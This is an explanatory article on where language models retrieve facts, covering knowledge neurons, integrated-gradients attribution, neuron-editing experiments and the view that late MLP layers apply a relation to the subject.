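# Knowledge neurons and final-position MLPs: do language models retrieve facts after reading the question?

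## How a language model completes a factual sentence

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives every possible next word a probability. If the text is "The capital of Canada is", a competent model ranks "Ottawa" first. The model computes this ranking through a fixed sequence of arithmetic on the text and its weights, rather than by looking up Canada in a table of capitals. The weights are numbers tuned by training on a large body of text. The fact must come out of the weights at some point in the sequence, and researchers have disagreed about where since 2021.

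Some researchers hold that the model retrieves the fact late, at the position where it predicts the answer, through small units called neurons in its MLP layers. Others hold that the model gathers facts about Canada earlier, at the word "Canada", and that attention then extracts the right one. Still others doubt that the neurons store knowledge in any serious sense and think they track patterns of words. The dispute matters in practice because if a fact were stored in a handful of neurons, an engineer could correct it there without changing the rest of the model. Several methods for editing models are based on that hope.

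Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and answer, here (Canada, capital, Ottawa). The model receives the subject and relation and must produce the answer. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) used such triples in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* and counted a model as knowing a fact if it could complete the matching sentence correctly.

### Tokens, the residual stream and attention

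The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "The capital of Canada is" makes five tokens. A rarer name can split into several, as "Pietro Mennea" does into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. The largest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 48 layers.

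A layer does not replace the vector at a position. It adds to it, in two steps, one by attention and one by the MLP:

$$x^{\ell} = x^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the vector at one token position after layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ is what attention adds and $m^{\ell}$ is what the MLP adds. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularised the name residual stream for this running sum and described it as a communication channel. What one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them deletes it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last token by an output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The next word therefore depends only on the final vector at "is", so anything the network has computed at "Canada" has to reach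 that position to affect the prediction.

Attention moves information between token positions. Each layer has several attention heads. At each position, a head assigns weights to the available positions, mixes their contents in those proportions, and adds a transformed version of the mix to the current position. For example, a head at "is" might put nearly all its weight on "Canada" and copy part of the state at that position. Separate sets of parameters determine where a head reads from and what it copies. In GPT-type models, a causal mask sets the weight on later tokens to zero, so a position can draw only on itself and earlier ones.

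### The MLP as a sum over neurons

The MLP, also known as the feed-forward layer, works on one position at a time and moves nothing between positions. If $h$ is the state that reaches it, its update is a sum over neurons (leaving out constant terms):

$$m = \sum_{j} \sigma(k_j \cdot h)\; v_j$$

Neuron $j$ has an input vector $k_j$ and an output vector $v_j$. The product $k_j \cdot h$ measures how well the current state $h$ matches the input vector. The function $\sigma$ converts this match into an activation, and the neuron adds $v_j$, multiplied by the activation, to the residual stream. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream vector has numbers. Because $h$ is the neuron's only input, a neuron at "is" can respond to Canada only if attention has already brought information about Canada to that position.

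Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that this sum works like a memory. The input vector is a key, which detects a pattern in the text so far, and the output vector is a value, which raises the probability of words likely to follow. (These are not the keys and values in attention.) To test this, they sampled ten neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model and collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each neuron most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. In lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial, such as text ending in "substitutes". In higher layers they concerned meaning, such as text about television shows or about one thing being part of another.

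The evidence for the values was weaker. In the upper layers, the word ranked highest by a neuron's output vector was the actual next word of the neuron's strongest training example in up to 3.5% of cases. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but still a small minority. Single neurons also did not usually determine what a layer added. Between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer were active on a typical input, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked word differed from the top-ranked word of every one of its neurons.

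Dai and colleagues further supposed that some key-value pairs hold facts. They used a gradient-based score to identify the neurons responsible for a given answer and named these knowledge neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same summation formula and offers knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of it.

### What each position has access to

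Most of the argument concerns two positions in the prompt. The final position is the last token, "is", and the model predicts the next word from its state. The last subject position is the last token of the subject's name, the first place where the whole name is available. "Canada" is a single token, but "Pietro Mennea" is four, and the state at "nea" is the first that can combine them all. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, tested the importance of this position by letting GPT-2's final position attend to only one token of the subject. The prediction usually stayed the same if that token was the last one. Otherwise the probability of the answer typically fell by half or more.

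In the prompt "Canada's capital is", "Canada" comes before the words that specify the question, and the causal mask prevents its state from depending on anything to its right. The state would be the same if the sentence continued "Canada's currency is" or "Canada's largest lake is". The MLP layers may add a lot of information about Canada at that position, but that information cannot depend on the question. *Segment-Based Attention Masking for GPTs* (2024) treats this as a defect, since the model cannot use a question at the end of a prompt to interpret the text before it, and proposes relaxing the mask while the model processes the prompt.

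In "The capital of Canada is", the relation comes before the subject. The causal mask therefore lets attention at "Canada" draw on "capital", and the hidden state there may already favour information about capitals, or Ottawa in particular. Geva and colleagues split their 2023 data by word order and found that information from the subject reached the final position over the same range of layers whether the subject or the relation came first. This hints at a common mechanism, though the timing does not show what information was transferred.

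Researchers often treat "The capital of [s] is [t]" and "[s]'s capital is [t]" as interchangeable. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives this pair as an example of the simple paraphrases that tests of model editing rely on. But the difference matters for studying when a model recalls a fact. In "The capital of Canada is", the relation comes before the subject, so it can influence the subject's state. *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (Wang, Whyte and Xu, 2024) uses the template "Given banana, the color of this fruit is", which rules out this influence by putting the subject first.

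BERT, the model that Dai and colleagues studied, fills in a blank instead of continuing a text. It has no causal mask, so every position can draw on the whole sentence. The masked token, a placeholder for the answer, corresponds to the final position in a model that continues a text. Dai and colleagues looked for knowledge neurons only at the masked token. In BERT, the state at "Canada" may depend on the relation regardless of which comes first, so arguments from word order don't apply.

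### Enrichment and query-dependent retrieval

In subject enrichment, early MLP layers write many attributes of the subject into the state at the last subject position. Given "Canada's capital is", they would add information about Ottawa, Toronto, hockey and the dollar before the word "capital" has any effect, using only the subject as input. In query-dependent retrieval, the model fetches a fact with a computation that already has both the subject and the relation as input.

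A model may use the relation in a question to retrieve a fact from its weights or to select a fact it has already retrieved. Suppose enrichment has added Ottawa to the residual stream at "Canada", and an attention head at "is" then picks it out because the question concerns a capital. This is selection, because the model retrieved the fact before using the relation. If Ottawa is absent from the residual stream until some component receives Canada and capital together and produces it, the retrieval is query-dependent. Token position alone does not distinguish the two cases. In "The capital of Canada is", an early MLP at "Canada" could also do query-dependent retrieval if attention had already brought "capital" there.

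A model could arrive at "Ottawa" in at least three ways. One is a lookup by a late MLP. Attention brings the identity of the subject to the final position, where the relation is already present. The combined state matches the input vectors of certain neurons, and their output vectors push the prediction towards "Ottawa".

In reading by attention, Ottawa is already among the attributes at the last subject position, and an attention head copies it to the final position. The head needs information about the relation to select the right attribute, and there is evidence that heads use this information. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) reports that changing the relation in a prompt shifts which heads read from the subject far more than changing the year does.

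The remaining possibility is that no component identifies the answer alone, and the answer emerges when the contributions of many components are added together. For example, some components might add three points to the score of every capital city, including Ottawa, Paris and Tokyo, while others add two points to everything Canadian, including Ottawa, Toronto and hockey. Ottawa would then have five points, Paris three and Toronto two. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes relation-driven attention heads, which attend to the relation's words and barely to the subject, and raise the scores of much the same answers whatever the subject is. Such heads would explain why wrong answers of the right type often rank just below the correct one.

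A single model may retrieve facts in more than one way. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) studied facts that models had learned during finetuning. They found one pathway at the subject and another at the last token, and either was sometimes enough by itself to recall the fact.

### How researchers intervene

Ablation means setting a component's output to zero, or to its average over many texts, and measuring how the probability of "Ottawa" changes. If the probability falls, the answer depended on the component. But a component may carry several kinds of information at once (that the sentence is English, that a place name comes next, that the country is Canada), and ablation removes them all, so a fall doesn't show which one mattered. If the probability doesn't fall, that is weak evidence that the component is unimportant, because other components sometimes compensate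 for a missing one (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. For example, a researcher saves a state from "The capital of France is", inserts it at the same place in a run on "The capital of Canada is", and checks whether the model now answers "Paris". Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, did this for several relations in four models. In the early and middle layers, swapping the state at the subject's token changed the answer in 90–100% of cases, while swapping it at the final position changed the answer in about 2%. In the late layers the pattern reversed. These results show where the model carries the information that distinguishes France from Canada, but not necessarily where it retrieves "Paris", since swapping the subject's state before the first layer is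 equivalent to changing the word in the prompt. Nief and colleagues add that a patch overwrites everything that had flowed into the state, so patching doesn't show whether a component extracts new information or passes old information along.

Attention knockout blocks one position from attending to another over a chosen range of layers. Blocking "is" from attending to "Canada" in successive windows of layers shows in which layers the answer depends on information moving directly from "Canada" to "is". It does not show what that information is, and some may already have moved in layers outside the window.

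Vocabulary projection applies the output matrix that normally follows the last layer to an intermediate vector and lists the words that score highest, without changing the model. Researchers call this the logit lens when they apply it to the residual stream. They also apply it to a single layer's update to the final position, and an extraction event occurs when the update's top-ranked word is the model's eventual answer. The method assumes that early and late layers encode a word in the same direction, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that it is unreliable in early layers and fails outright on some model families. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to a state would alter later outputs, but it also gives noisy results in early layers, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

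### Where the views part

Dai and colleagues found that changing certain neurons changes a model's answer, and took this as support for the idea that those neurons express facts. Niu and colleagues found that the same procedure also picks out neurons for the difference between "this" and "these", which is a matter of grammar rather than a stored fact. This suggests that an effect on the answer is not enough to show that a neuron expresses a fact.

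Researchers also disagree about what the late MLP layers contribute at the final position. These layers might raise the score of "Ottawa" specifically, or they might only raise the scores of cities or capitals in general, with attention determining which one the model outputs.

Researchers still disagree about how much recall happens after the model has processed the relation. In a 32-layer Mistral model, Wang and colleagues found that states at the final position carried the effect of the relation alone from about layer 4 to layer 15, and the effects of both relation and subject from layer 16 on. The final position therefore has both the subject and relation information needed for a query-dependent lookup throughout the second half of the network. The model may use those layers to retrieve the fact, or to transfer and strengthen an answer already present at the subject.

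## The knowledge neuron thesis

Dai and colleagues provided the first systematic evidence for lookup by late MLPs. They released a preprint in 2021 and published a revised version in 2022 that used many more facts and different settings.

Dai and colleagues applied the key-value picture of the MLP to single facts, such as Canada's capital. They proposed that the output vectors of a few neurons store the fact and that the neurons' activations control whether the model expresses it. If so, silencing these neurons should weaken the fact without affecting others, and rewriting their output vectors should change the answer. The neurons should also activate more on sentences that express the fact than on other sentences about Canada.

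Dai and colleagues tested this on BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in all. They took the facts from ParaRel, a dataset in which experts wrote several templates for each relation. For products and their makers, the templates include "[X] is produced by [Y]" and "[Y] and its product [X]". Dai and colleagues dropped relations with fewer than four templates, which left 34, and the published version of the paper covers 27,738 facts. Every answer is a single word.

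*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* examined neurons only at the masked token, so its method can neither find nor rule out a neuron that recalls Ottawa at the word "Canada". If attention had already brought Ottawa to the masked token, a neuron there that strengthened it would also score highly.

### The attribution score

The method gives each neuron a score for its contribution to the right answer. Let $\bar{w}$ be the neuron's activation in an ordinary run of the model. Let $P(w)$ be the probability of the correct answer when the researcher fixes this one neuron at $w$. The score is

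$$\text{Attr} = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

The variable $\alpha$ scales the neuron's activation from zero to its normal value. At each setting, the derivative measures how quickly the answer's probability changes with the activation. The integral averages these derivatives over the range, and multiplying by $\bar{w}$ gives the total change in probability.

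The formula applies integrated gradients, a method that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced for measuring how much each part of a network's input contributes to its output. The method integrates gradients along a path because the derivative at the endpoint can be misleading. The paper's example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the derivative is zero, which suggests that the input doesn't matter, even though setting it to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

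A computer can't evaluate the integral exactly, so Dai and colleagues replaced it with a sum over 20 steps:

$$\text{Attr} \approx \frac{\bar{w}}{20} \sum_{k=1}^{20} \frac{\partial P\left(\tfrac{k}{20}\bar{w}\right)}{\partial w}$$

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on the Canada prompt, and the probability of "Ottawa" depends on it as $P(w) = 0.10 + 0.05w^2$. The model gives "Ottawa" a probability of 0.30 normally and 0.10 with the neuron set to zero. The derivative is $0.1w$, which rises steadily from 0 to 0.2 as $w$ goes from 0 to 2, so its average is 0.1. Multiplying by the activation gives a score of 0.20. The 20-step sum adds derivatives of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.20, for a total of 2.1. Multiplying by 2/20 gives 0.21, which is slightly too high because the sum uses the derivative at the end of each step, where it is largest.

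### Why the score equals an ablation

The exact score in the example, 0.20, is also the difference between 0.30 and 0.10. This holds for any smooth curve. By the chain rule, the rate at which $P(\alpha\bar{w})$ changes with $\alpha$ is $\bar{w}$ times the derivative inside the integral. Integrating a rate of change gives the total change, so

$$\text{Attr} = P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$$

The score is the answer's probability minus its probability when the neuron is ablated by setting it to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues proved more generally that the contributions of all the inputs add up to the difference between the network's output and its output at the baseline. They noted that if only one input differs from the baseline, it receives the whole difference.

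The integral is therefore unnecessary for the formula as Dai and colleagues wrote it. One extra run of the model with the neuron set to zero would give the exact value, while the sum needs 20 gradient calculations to approximate it. Some later work describes the score as the effect of ablating the neuron. In *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), the score is the fall in the right answer's log-probability when a researcher switches the neuron off, although Dai and colleagues used the probability itself. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) starts from the ablation effect and approximates it by multiplying the neuron's activation by the gradient at that activation, because running a large model once for every neuron would take too much computation.

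The identity holds only if the calculation varies one neuron at a time. A program can save time by scaling all 3,072 neurons in a layer together and computing their gradients in one pass, but then only the sum of the scores equals the effect of silencing the whole layer, as *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) also describes. Each score is the neuron's share of the layer's effect, which may differ from the effect of silencing that neuron alone.

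### From scores to knowledge neurons

For each prompt, the published version keeps neurons that score more than 0.2 times the highest score. If the highest score is 0.21, the cut-off is 0.042, so a neuron that scores 0.06 is kept and one that scores 0.03 is dropped. Because the cut-off is relative, every prompt with at least one positive score yields at least one neuron, even if no neuron has much effect on the answer.

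Dai and colleagues expected some of these neurons to respond to grammar or wording. To remove them, they scored each neuron on several paraphrases of the same fact and kept only neurons that passed the cut-off in a large enough share of the paraphrases. With five paraphrases and a required share of 70%, for example, a neuron must pass in at least four.

This step removes neurons that respond to the wording of one template. But paraphrases of a fact share a subject and an answer, so they also share the type of word that belongs in the blank. A neuron that fires whenever the answer should be a capital city would fire on every paraphrase of the Canada prompt, so the refinement would not remove it.

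In the published version, Dai and colleagues found an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact. This number is partly a result of their procedure, because they adjusted the required share for each relation, starting from 70%, until the average fell between two and five. In the preprint, the average was 5.99, with a score cut-off of 0.3 and a fixed share of 50%.

Most of the neurons were in the top layers, which fits the idea of a late lookup. But neurons in those layers also affect the answer more directly, because few layers separate them from the prediction.

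Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, against 0.09 for two facts with different relations. As a baseline, Dai and colleagues also selected the neurons with the highest raw activation and filtered them in a similar way. This found 3.96 neurons per fact, but two facts shared an average of 2.85 within a relation and 1.92 across relations. The attribution score clearly separates relations better than activation does. However, nearly a third of a fact's neurons also belong to another fact with the same relation, so those neurons can't be what distinguishes Ottawa from Paris.

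### Suppressing and doubling the neurons

Dai and colleagues then set the neurons' activations to zero, which lowered the answer's probability by 29.03% on average. Doubling the activations raised it by 31.17%. These are relative changes, so the drop takes a probability of 0.40 to about 0.28, which may still be the highest of any word. Suppressing the baseline's neurons lowered the probability by 1.47%, and doubling their activations lowered it by 1.27%.

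The published version of the paper compared two ways of choosing neurons, while the preprint measured the same intervention's effect on an unrelated fact.

| | Preprint (2021) | Published version (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 50 for each of 34 relations | 27,738 in 34 relations |
| Score cut-off | 0.3 of the highest score | 0.2 of the highest score |
| Neurons per fact | 5.99 | 4.13 |
| Effect of suppression | −37.03% | −29.03% |
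| Effect of doubling | +46.42% | +31.17% |
| Comparison | Unrelated facts: −0.39% suppressed, −0.15% doubled | Baseline neurons: −1.47% suppressed, −1.27% doubled |

The suppression result partly repeats the selection rule. If a neuron's score is the drop in the answer's probability when that neuron is set to zero, the method selects neurons whose suppression lowers that probability, and the test then measures the same effect. Some drop was therefore close to guaranteed, and the baseline was bound to do worse because activation alone doesn't select for influence on the answer.

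The size of the drop is still informative, because the effects of several neurons need not add up. Two neurons might do the same job, so that silencing either one barely lowers the answer's probability but silencing both lowers it a lot. Doubling the activations is a more independent test, since the score covers only activations between zero and the normal value. If the answer's probability had levelled off at the normal value, doubling would have had no effect.

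The preprint's comparison tests whether the neurons are specific to a fact. The tiny effect on unrelated facts makes it unlikely that BERT needs these neurons for every prediction. But a randomly chosen fact usually differs from the original in subject, relation and type of answer. Silencing a neuron that promotes capital cities in general would have little effect on a question about the maker of a car. A stricter test would silence the neurons for Canada's capital and then ask BERT for France's.

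The developer of the open-source repository *knowledge neurons* repeated the experiment on a version of BERT-base that ignores capital letters. The reported results were similar, with somewhat larger effects on unrelated facts. The developer suspected that the "unrelated" fact was sometimes the same fact under another identifier. The evaluation script, *pararel_evaluate.py*, selects and suppresses neurons on the same prompts, although the suppression test should have used different ones, according to a comment in the code. When the script should double the neurons' activations to measure the effect on unrelated facts, it suppresses them instead, so it does not test that part of the original result.

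The repository extended the method to GPT-type models by examining the last token of the prompt instead of the masked token. The original result may not carry over to these models. *Darkness Visible* (2026) attempted a replication on GPT-2 and found that silencing the 20 highest-scoring neurons raised the answer's probability.

### What activates the neurons

Dai and colleagues recognised that it would be unfair to measure the neurons' activations on the prompts used to select them, so they collected new sentences from the Bing search engine. For each fact, one group of sentences contained the subject and the answer, with the answer masked. A control group contained the subject but not the answer, with a random word masked. A second control group consisted of prompts drawn at random from the collection.

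In the published version, the neurons' average activation was 0.485 on sentences with the subject and answer, 0.019 on sentences with only the subject, and −0.018 on random sentences. The preprint's figures were almost the same, at 0.451, 0.020 and −0.018. The neurons therefore respond to sentences that weren't used to select them, so they don't merely fit the ParaRel templates. The subject-only result also shows that the word "Canada" isn't enough to activate them.

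But the control prompts differ from the test prompts in the kind of word that fills the blank. In a sentence about Canada and Ottawa, the missing word is "Ottawa", while in a control sentence about Canada it could be "the", "winter" or "signed". Dai and colleagues measured the neurons at the blank, where the model's state reflects the kind of word it expects, so a neuron that responds to any upcoming city name would show the same gap as one that stores Canada's capital. Better controls would keep the type of answer fixed. For example, a sentence about Canada's largest city has the same subject and also needs a city name, and a sentence about where the Canadian parliament meets needs "Ottawa" without asking for the capital.

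Examples in the preprint do come closer to this. Dai and colleagues ranked the sentences that contained both the subject and the answer by how strongly they activated the neurons:

| Fact | Strong activation | Weak activation |
|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijan, capital, Baku | "Baku is the capital and largest city of Azerbaijan" (9.40) | "Time for sunrise in Baku – Azerbaijan" (0.54) |
| Kurt Schwertsik, place of birth, Vienna | "Kurt Schwertsik was born in 1935 in Vienna" (4.96) | "Kurt Schwertsik studied at the Vienna Academy of Music" (−0.31) |
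| Solomon Islands, official language, English | "English is the official language of Solomon Islands" (11.08) | "Teach English in Solomon Islands" (0.24) |

Each pair has the same subject and the same missing word, so neither can explain the difference in activation. The pairs are better evidence than the group averages, though there are only a few of them. They show that the neurons are sensitive to the relation, but not that the neurons are sensitive to the particular fact, because the strongly activating sentences also contain words such as "capital", "born" and "official language". A neuron that activates on the wording of the relation, whatever the subject, would behave the same way.

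The preprint's lists of neurons contain a possible example of such generality. Neuron 1122 in layer 10 appears both for Baku as the capital of Azerbaijan and for Vienna as the birthplace of Kurt Schwertsik. The subjects and relations differ, but both answers are cities. This is only an illustration, because neurons shared across relations are rare on average.

The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) noted that attribution methods find neurons that matter for a prediction but don't show what concept those neurons have learned. It suggested searching a body of text for what activates them. The Bing experiment is such a search, but its controls leave several concepts possible. Niu and colleagues later tested one alternative directly by applying the method to grammar.

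### Editing facts through neurons

Dai and colleagues used the neurons to change what the model says. To replace an old answer with a new one, they edited the output vector $v_j$ of each knowledge neuron. In the preprint, the edit is

$$v_j \leftarrow v_j - e_{\text{old}} + e_{\text{new}}$$

where $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ are the embeddings of the two words, the vectors by which the model represents them. Adding a word's embedding to the residual stream tends to raise that word's score. The preprint gives three examples in which the edit corrected a mistake. BERT had completed "Steve Jobs works for" with "Microsoft", and after a change to four neurons it answered "Apple". Edits to five neurons changed the official language of Haiti from English to French, and edits to seven changed the language of CherryPy, a software package, from English to Python.

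The published version tested the edit more systematically, on ten facts per relation that the model already knew, and scaled the two embeddings. Each edit was meant to replace the correct answer with a different one of the same type. The model's answer changed in 48.5% of cases and became the intended answer in 34.4%. Editing the same number of random neurons changed the answer in 4.7% of cases and never produced the intended one.

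A success rate of about a third with around four neurons is striking, but far from reliable. The edit could also work even if the neurons had not stored the old fact, because any neuron that is strongly active on this prompt and rarely active elsewhere would carry a newly added word into the prediction. Random neurons are a weak comparison, since most of them may be barely active on the prompt. A stronger test would edit neurons that are just as active but have low attribution scores.

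In the second case study, the goal was to erase all the facts for one relation. Dai and colleagues identified the knowledge neurons for every fact in the relation and kept those that belonged to at least five facts. They then replaced each neuron's output vector with the embedding of the placeholder that BERT uses for unknown words. The preprint reports the model's accuracy before and after:

| Relation | Neurons edited | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share erased |
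|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 6 | 2.62% | 1.08% | 58.82% |
| Country of citizenship | 18 | 43.33% | 26.44% | 38.97% |
| Occupation | 9 | 1.09% | 0.55% | 50.00% |
| Work location | 27 | 32.40% | 12.80% | 60.49% |

The results for birthplaces and occupations mean little, because the model knew almost none of these facts before the edit. The work location result is more impressive, since erasing 27 of 36,864 neurons caused a loss of more than half. Dai and colleagues also measured perplexity, which rises as a model finds the correct words less predictable, on prompts about other relations. It rose by 2% to 14%, and rose most after they erased work locations, the edit that involved the most neurons.

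This experiment shows that some neurons matter to many facts with the same relation, and a neuron that signals "a city comes next" could produce that result. It therefore provides little support for the idea that individual facts have their own neurons.

This possibility interested researchers concerned with AI safety. A forum post about the work of Dai and colleagues argued that erasure might have the most concrete safety applications if it could be scaled up to remove all the relevant knowledge. For example, the post suggested ensuring that an AI system built for people to study does not contain a model of humans. It also took the simple key-value edits as a sign that language models might be much easier to understand than people had thought.

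### Knowledge neurons as a gauge of recall

Later researchers began using knowledge neurons to measure factual recall. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) studied questions that combine two facts, such as "Who is the chairperson of the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice?" The model has to identify General Motors as the manufacturer and then recall who chairs it. The study built 4,550 such questions and tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It considered only questions for which the model knew both facts separately.

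For each fact, the study located knowledge neurons with integrated gradients and defined a KN score as their average activation. It assumed that a fact has the same neurons in a simple question and in a two-step one. When the models answered directly, the scores were 8% to 13% lower on two-step questions than on simple ones. When the prompt included worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, the scores on two-step questions were 1% to 17% higher than on simple ones. The study concluded that models often fail to recall the facts they need and that reasoning in steps helps them recall those facts.

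It then multiplied the activations of both facts' neurons on questions the models had answered wrongly. This corrected 31% to 38% of the errors. Amplifying an equal number of random neurons corrected 3% in Mistral-7B and 1% in LLaMA3-8B, but 18% in LLaMA2-7B. Suppressing the neurons on questions the models had answered correctly made 64% to 92% of the answers wrong, compared with 4% to 26% for random neurons.

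These interventions are less direct evidence about recall than they appear. The second fact's answer is also the answer to the whole question, and the study selected that fact's neurons because they raise the probability of that answer, so amplifying them may simply push the model towards the right word. The first fact's neurons are more informative because they promote "General Motors", which isn't the final answer. Amplifying only these neurons corrected 18% to 21% of the errors. This was far more than random neurons corrected in two of the models, but barely more than the 18% they corrected in LLaMA2-7B.

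The KN score also depends on the thesis it appears to support. The next word is "General Motors" in the simple question about the car's maker, but a person's name in the two-step question. A lower activation in the two-step question might mean that the model failed to recall the manufacturer, or only that it wasn't about to write a company's name. The assumption that a fact keeps the same neurons is also doubtful, because later work found that the neurons vary with the wording of the question.

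### Continued use in 2025 and 2026

*Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) describes Dai and colleagues' work as a template in which researchers score neurons, select the highest-scoring ones and intervene to check their effects. Others have applied the template to neurons for social bias, particular languages and cultural knowledge. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) used it to look for neurons that express the same fact in several languages, and warned that locating neurons with one prompt per fact may give inaccurate results. *Truth Neurons* (2025) extended the search beyond MLPs to attention modules, looking for neurons that affect whether a model can tell true statements from false ones.

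In these applications, the target is often no longer a fact. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (Pan, Raj and colleagues, 2026) used the same formula, with a relative cut-off and a sharing requirement, to find neurons that encode knowledge about social bias. The prompts were yes-or-no questions, such as whether race influences problem-solving skills. The method amplifies the selected neurons at run time without changing the model's weights. In tests on three models, it had the best average rank for reducing bias of the approaches compared, and it largely preserved general reasoning ability. This is good evidence that the score finds useful places to intervene, but weaker evidence that these neurons store knowledge, because the score measures a neuron's effect on the words "Yes" and "No".

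Researchers have also used the name for neurons found by other methods. Sato and Takagi (2025), in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, looked for knowledge neurons in MiniGPT-4, a model that describes images. They removed an object such as a bear from a picture, kept the neurons whose activations changed most, and filtered these with a different gradient score. Most of the neurons they found were in the middle to later layers, and adding noise to them tended to remove the object from the caption. These neurons respond to an object in an image, so they differ in kind from neurons that link a country to its capital.

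Some recent work treats the original thesis as settled. *SCoNE* (2026), which aims to help models use retrieved documents more reliably, cites Dai and colleagues for the claim that factual knowledge is localised in specific MLP neurons, then uses integrated gradients to choose which neurons to edit. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, more cautiously describes gradients as a local proxy that doesn't establish that a neuron is causally necessary, since later layers may offset its effect. It notes that researchers usually follow gradient analysis with direct interventions.

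## The view that late MLPs apply the relation to the subject

Dai and colleagues scored neurons by their effect on the answer. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, followed the state at the final position from layer to layer to find where the answer appears. They proposed that a model answers a question about Poland's capital much as a program evaluates a function. In their account, the state first represents Poland, the function's argument. An MLP in the later layers then applies the function, written get_capital(x), and the state comes to represent Warsaw.

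On this view, the late MLP transforms the subject into the answer at the final position, rather than strengthening an answer that attention has already copied there.

### Poland, then Warsaw

Merullo and colleagues applied vocabulary projection to the final position after every layer. The six models were four sizes of GPT-2, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and BLOOM (176 billion). Each prompt contained one worked example followed by a question of the same kind. The models had to name the capital of one of 248 countries and territories, write a colour with a capital letter ("brown" to "Brown"), or put one of 1,567 verbs in the past tense. Only the first task involves facts in the usual sense, but all three require the model to produce a word that isn't in the prompt.

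GPT-2 medium has 24 layers, numbered from 0. When the prompt gave Somalia's capital as the example and asked for Poland's, the early layers decoded to nonsense. The top-ranked word was "Poland" after layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 onwards. Merullo and colleagues call these stages argument formation, function application and saturation, when the top word stops changing. They found that an MLP's update usually caused the switch from subject to answer.

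On prompts the models answered correctly, the subject rose in the rankings and then fell as the answer rose past it. The answer overtook the subject about two-thirds of the way through the network, even in models of very different sizes, and the crossing was clearer in the larger ones.

This sequence is hard to explain if attention simply copies "Warsaw" from the word "Poland", because we would not then expect "Poland" to appear first. But a state whose top-ranked word is "Poland" may already favour "Warsaw" over other cities, and the results of the next experiment suggest that it does.

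### One vector for every country

If the MLP applies a general function, its output should work on other countries too. Merullo and colleagues saved the vector that layer 19's MLP had added in the Poland prompt and tested it on unrelated text, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The pattern leads the model to predict "China" next, but the text has nothing to do with capitals. They replaced the output of every MLP from layer 18 to layer 23 with the saved vector and checked whether "Beijing" rose in the model's predictions.

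The capital-city vector raised the correct capital from roughly 10th place to 3rd on average, and put it first for 21.3% of countries. The equivalent vector for capitalising words put the right word first in 53.5% of cases, and the one for past tenses did so in 7.8%. The capital-city vector came from a prompt about a country, but it also worked on US states, raising their capitals from about 17th place to 4th.

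The vector also helped with ordinary questions. Without a worked example, GPT-2 medium tends to answer "What is the capital of Poland?" with a full sentence, so its first word is "The". Inserting the capital vector raised the share of questions for which the model named the capital immediately from 5.6% to 33.0%.

The success of a single vector is good evidence that the MLP's contribution to this task is general. But it also limits what the MLP can be contributing. Suppose $x$ is the state before the intervention, $o$ is the saved vector, and $e_w$ is the row of the output matrix for word $w$. Leaving out normalisation and later attention layers, the word's score is

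$$e_w \cdot (x + o) = e_w \cdot x + e_w \cdot o$$

The second term is the same whether the text is about China or Japan. The vector can therefore raise "Beijing" above "China", but it can't make the model prefer "Beijing" to "Tokyo" for China and "Tokyo" to "Beijing" for Japan. That preference has to come from $x$. The starting rank also supports this, since the correct capital was already around 10th in a text that never mentions capitals.

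The paper's title refers to the same arithmetic in word2vec, an older method for representing words as vectors. In word2vec, the step from "Poland" to "Warsaw" is roughly the same as the step from "China" to "Beijing", so adding that step to a country's vector gives a vector near its capital's. If late MLPs work this way, they apply the relation but do not store the individual facts. The link between China and Beijing would lie in how the model represents the two words, or in information that earlier layers added to the state. Other experiments, from later in the debate, suggest that late MLPs more generally promote all answers of the right type.

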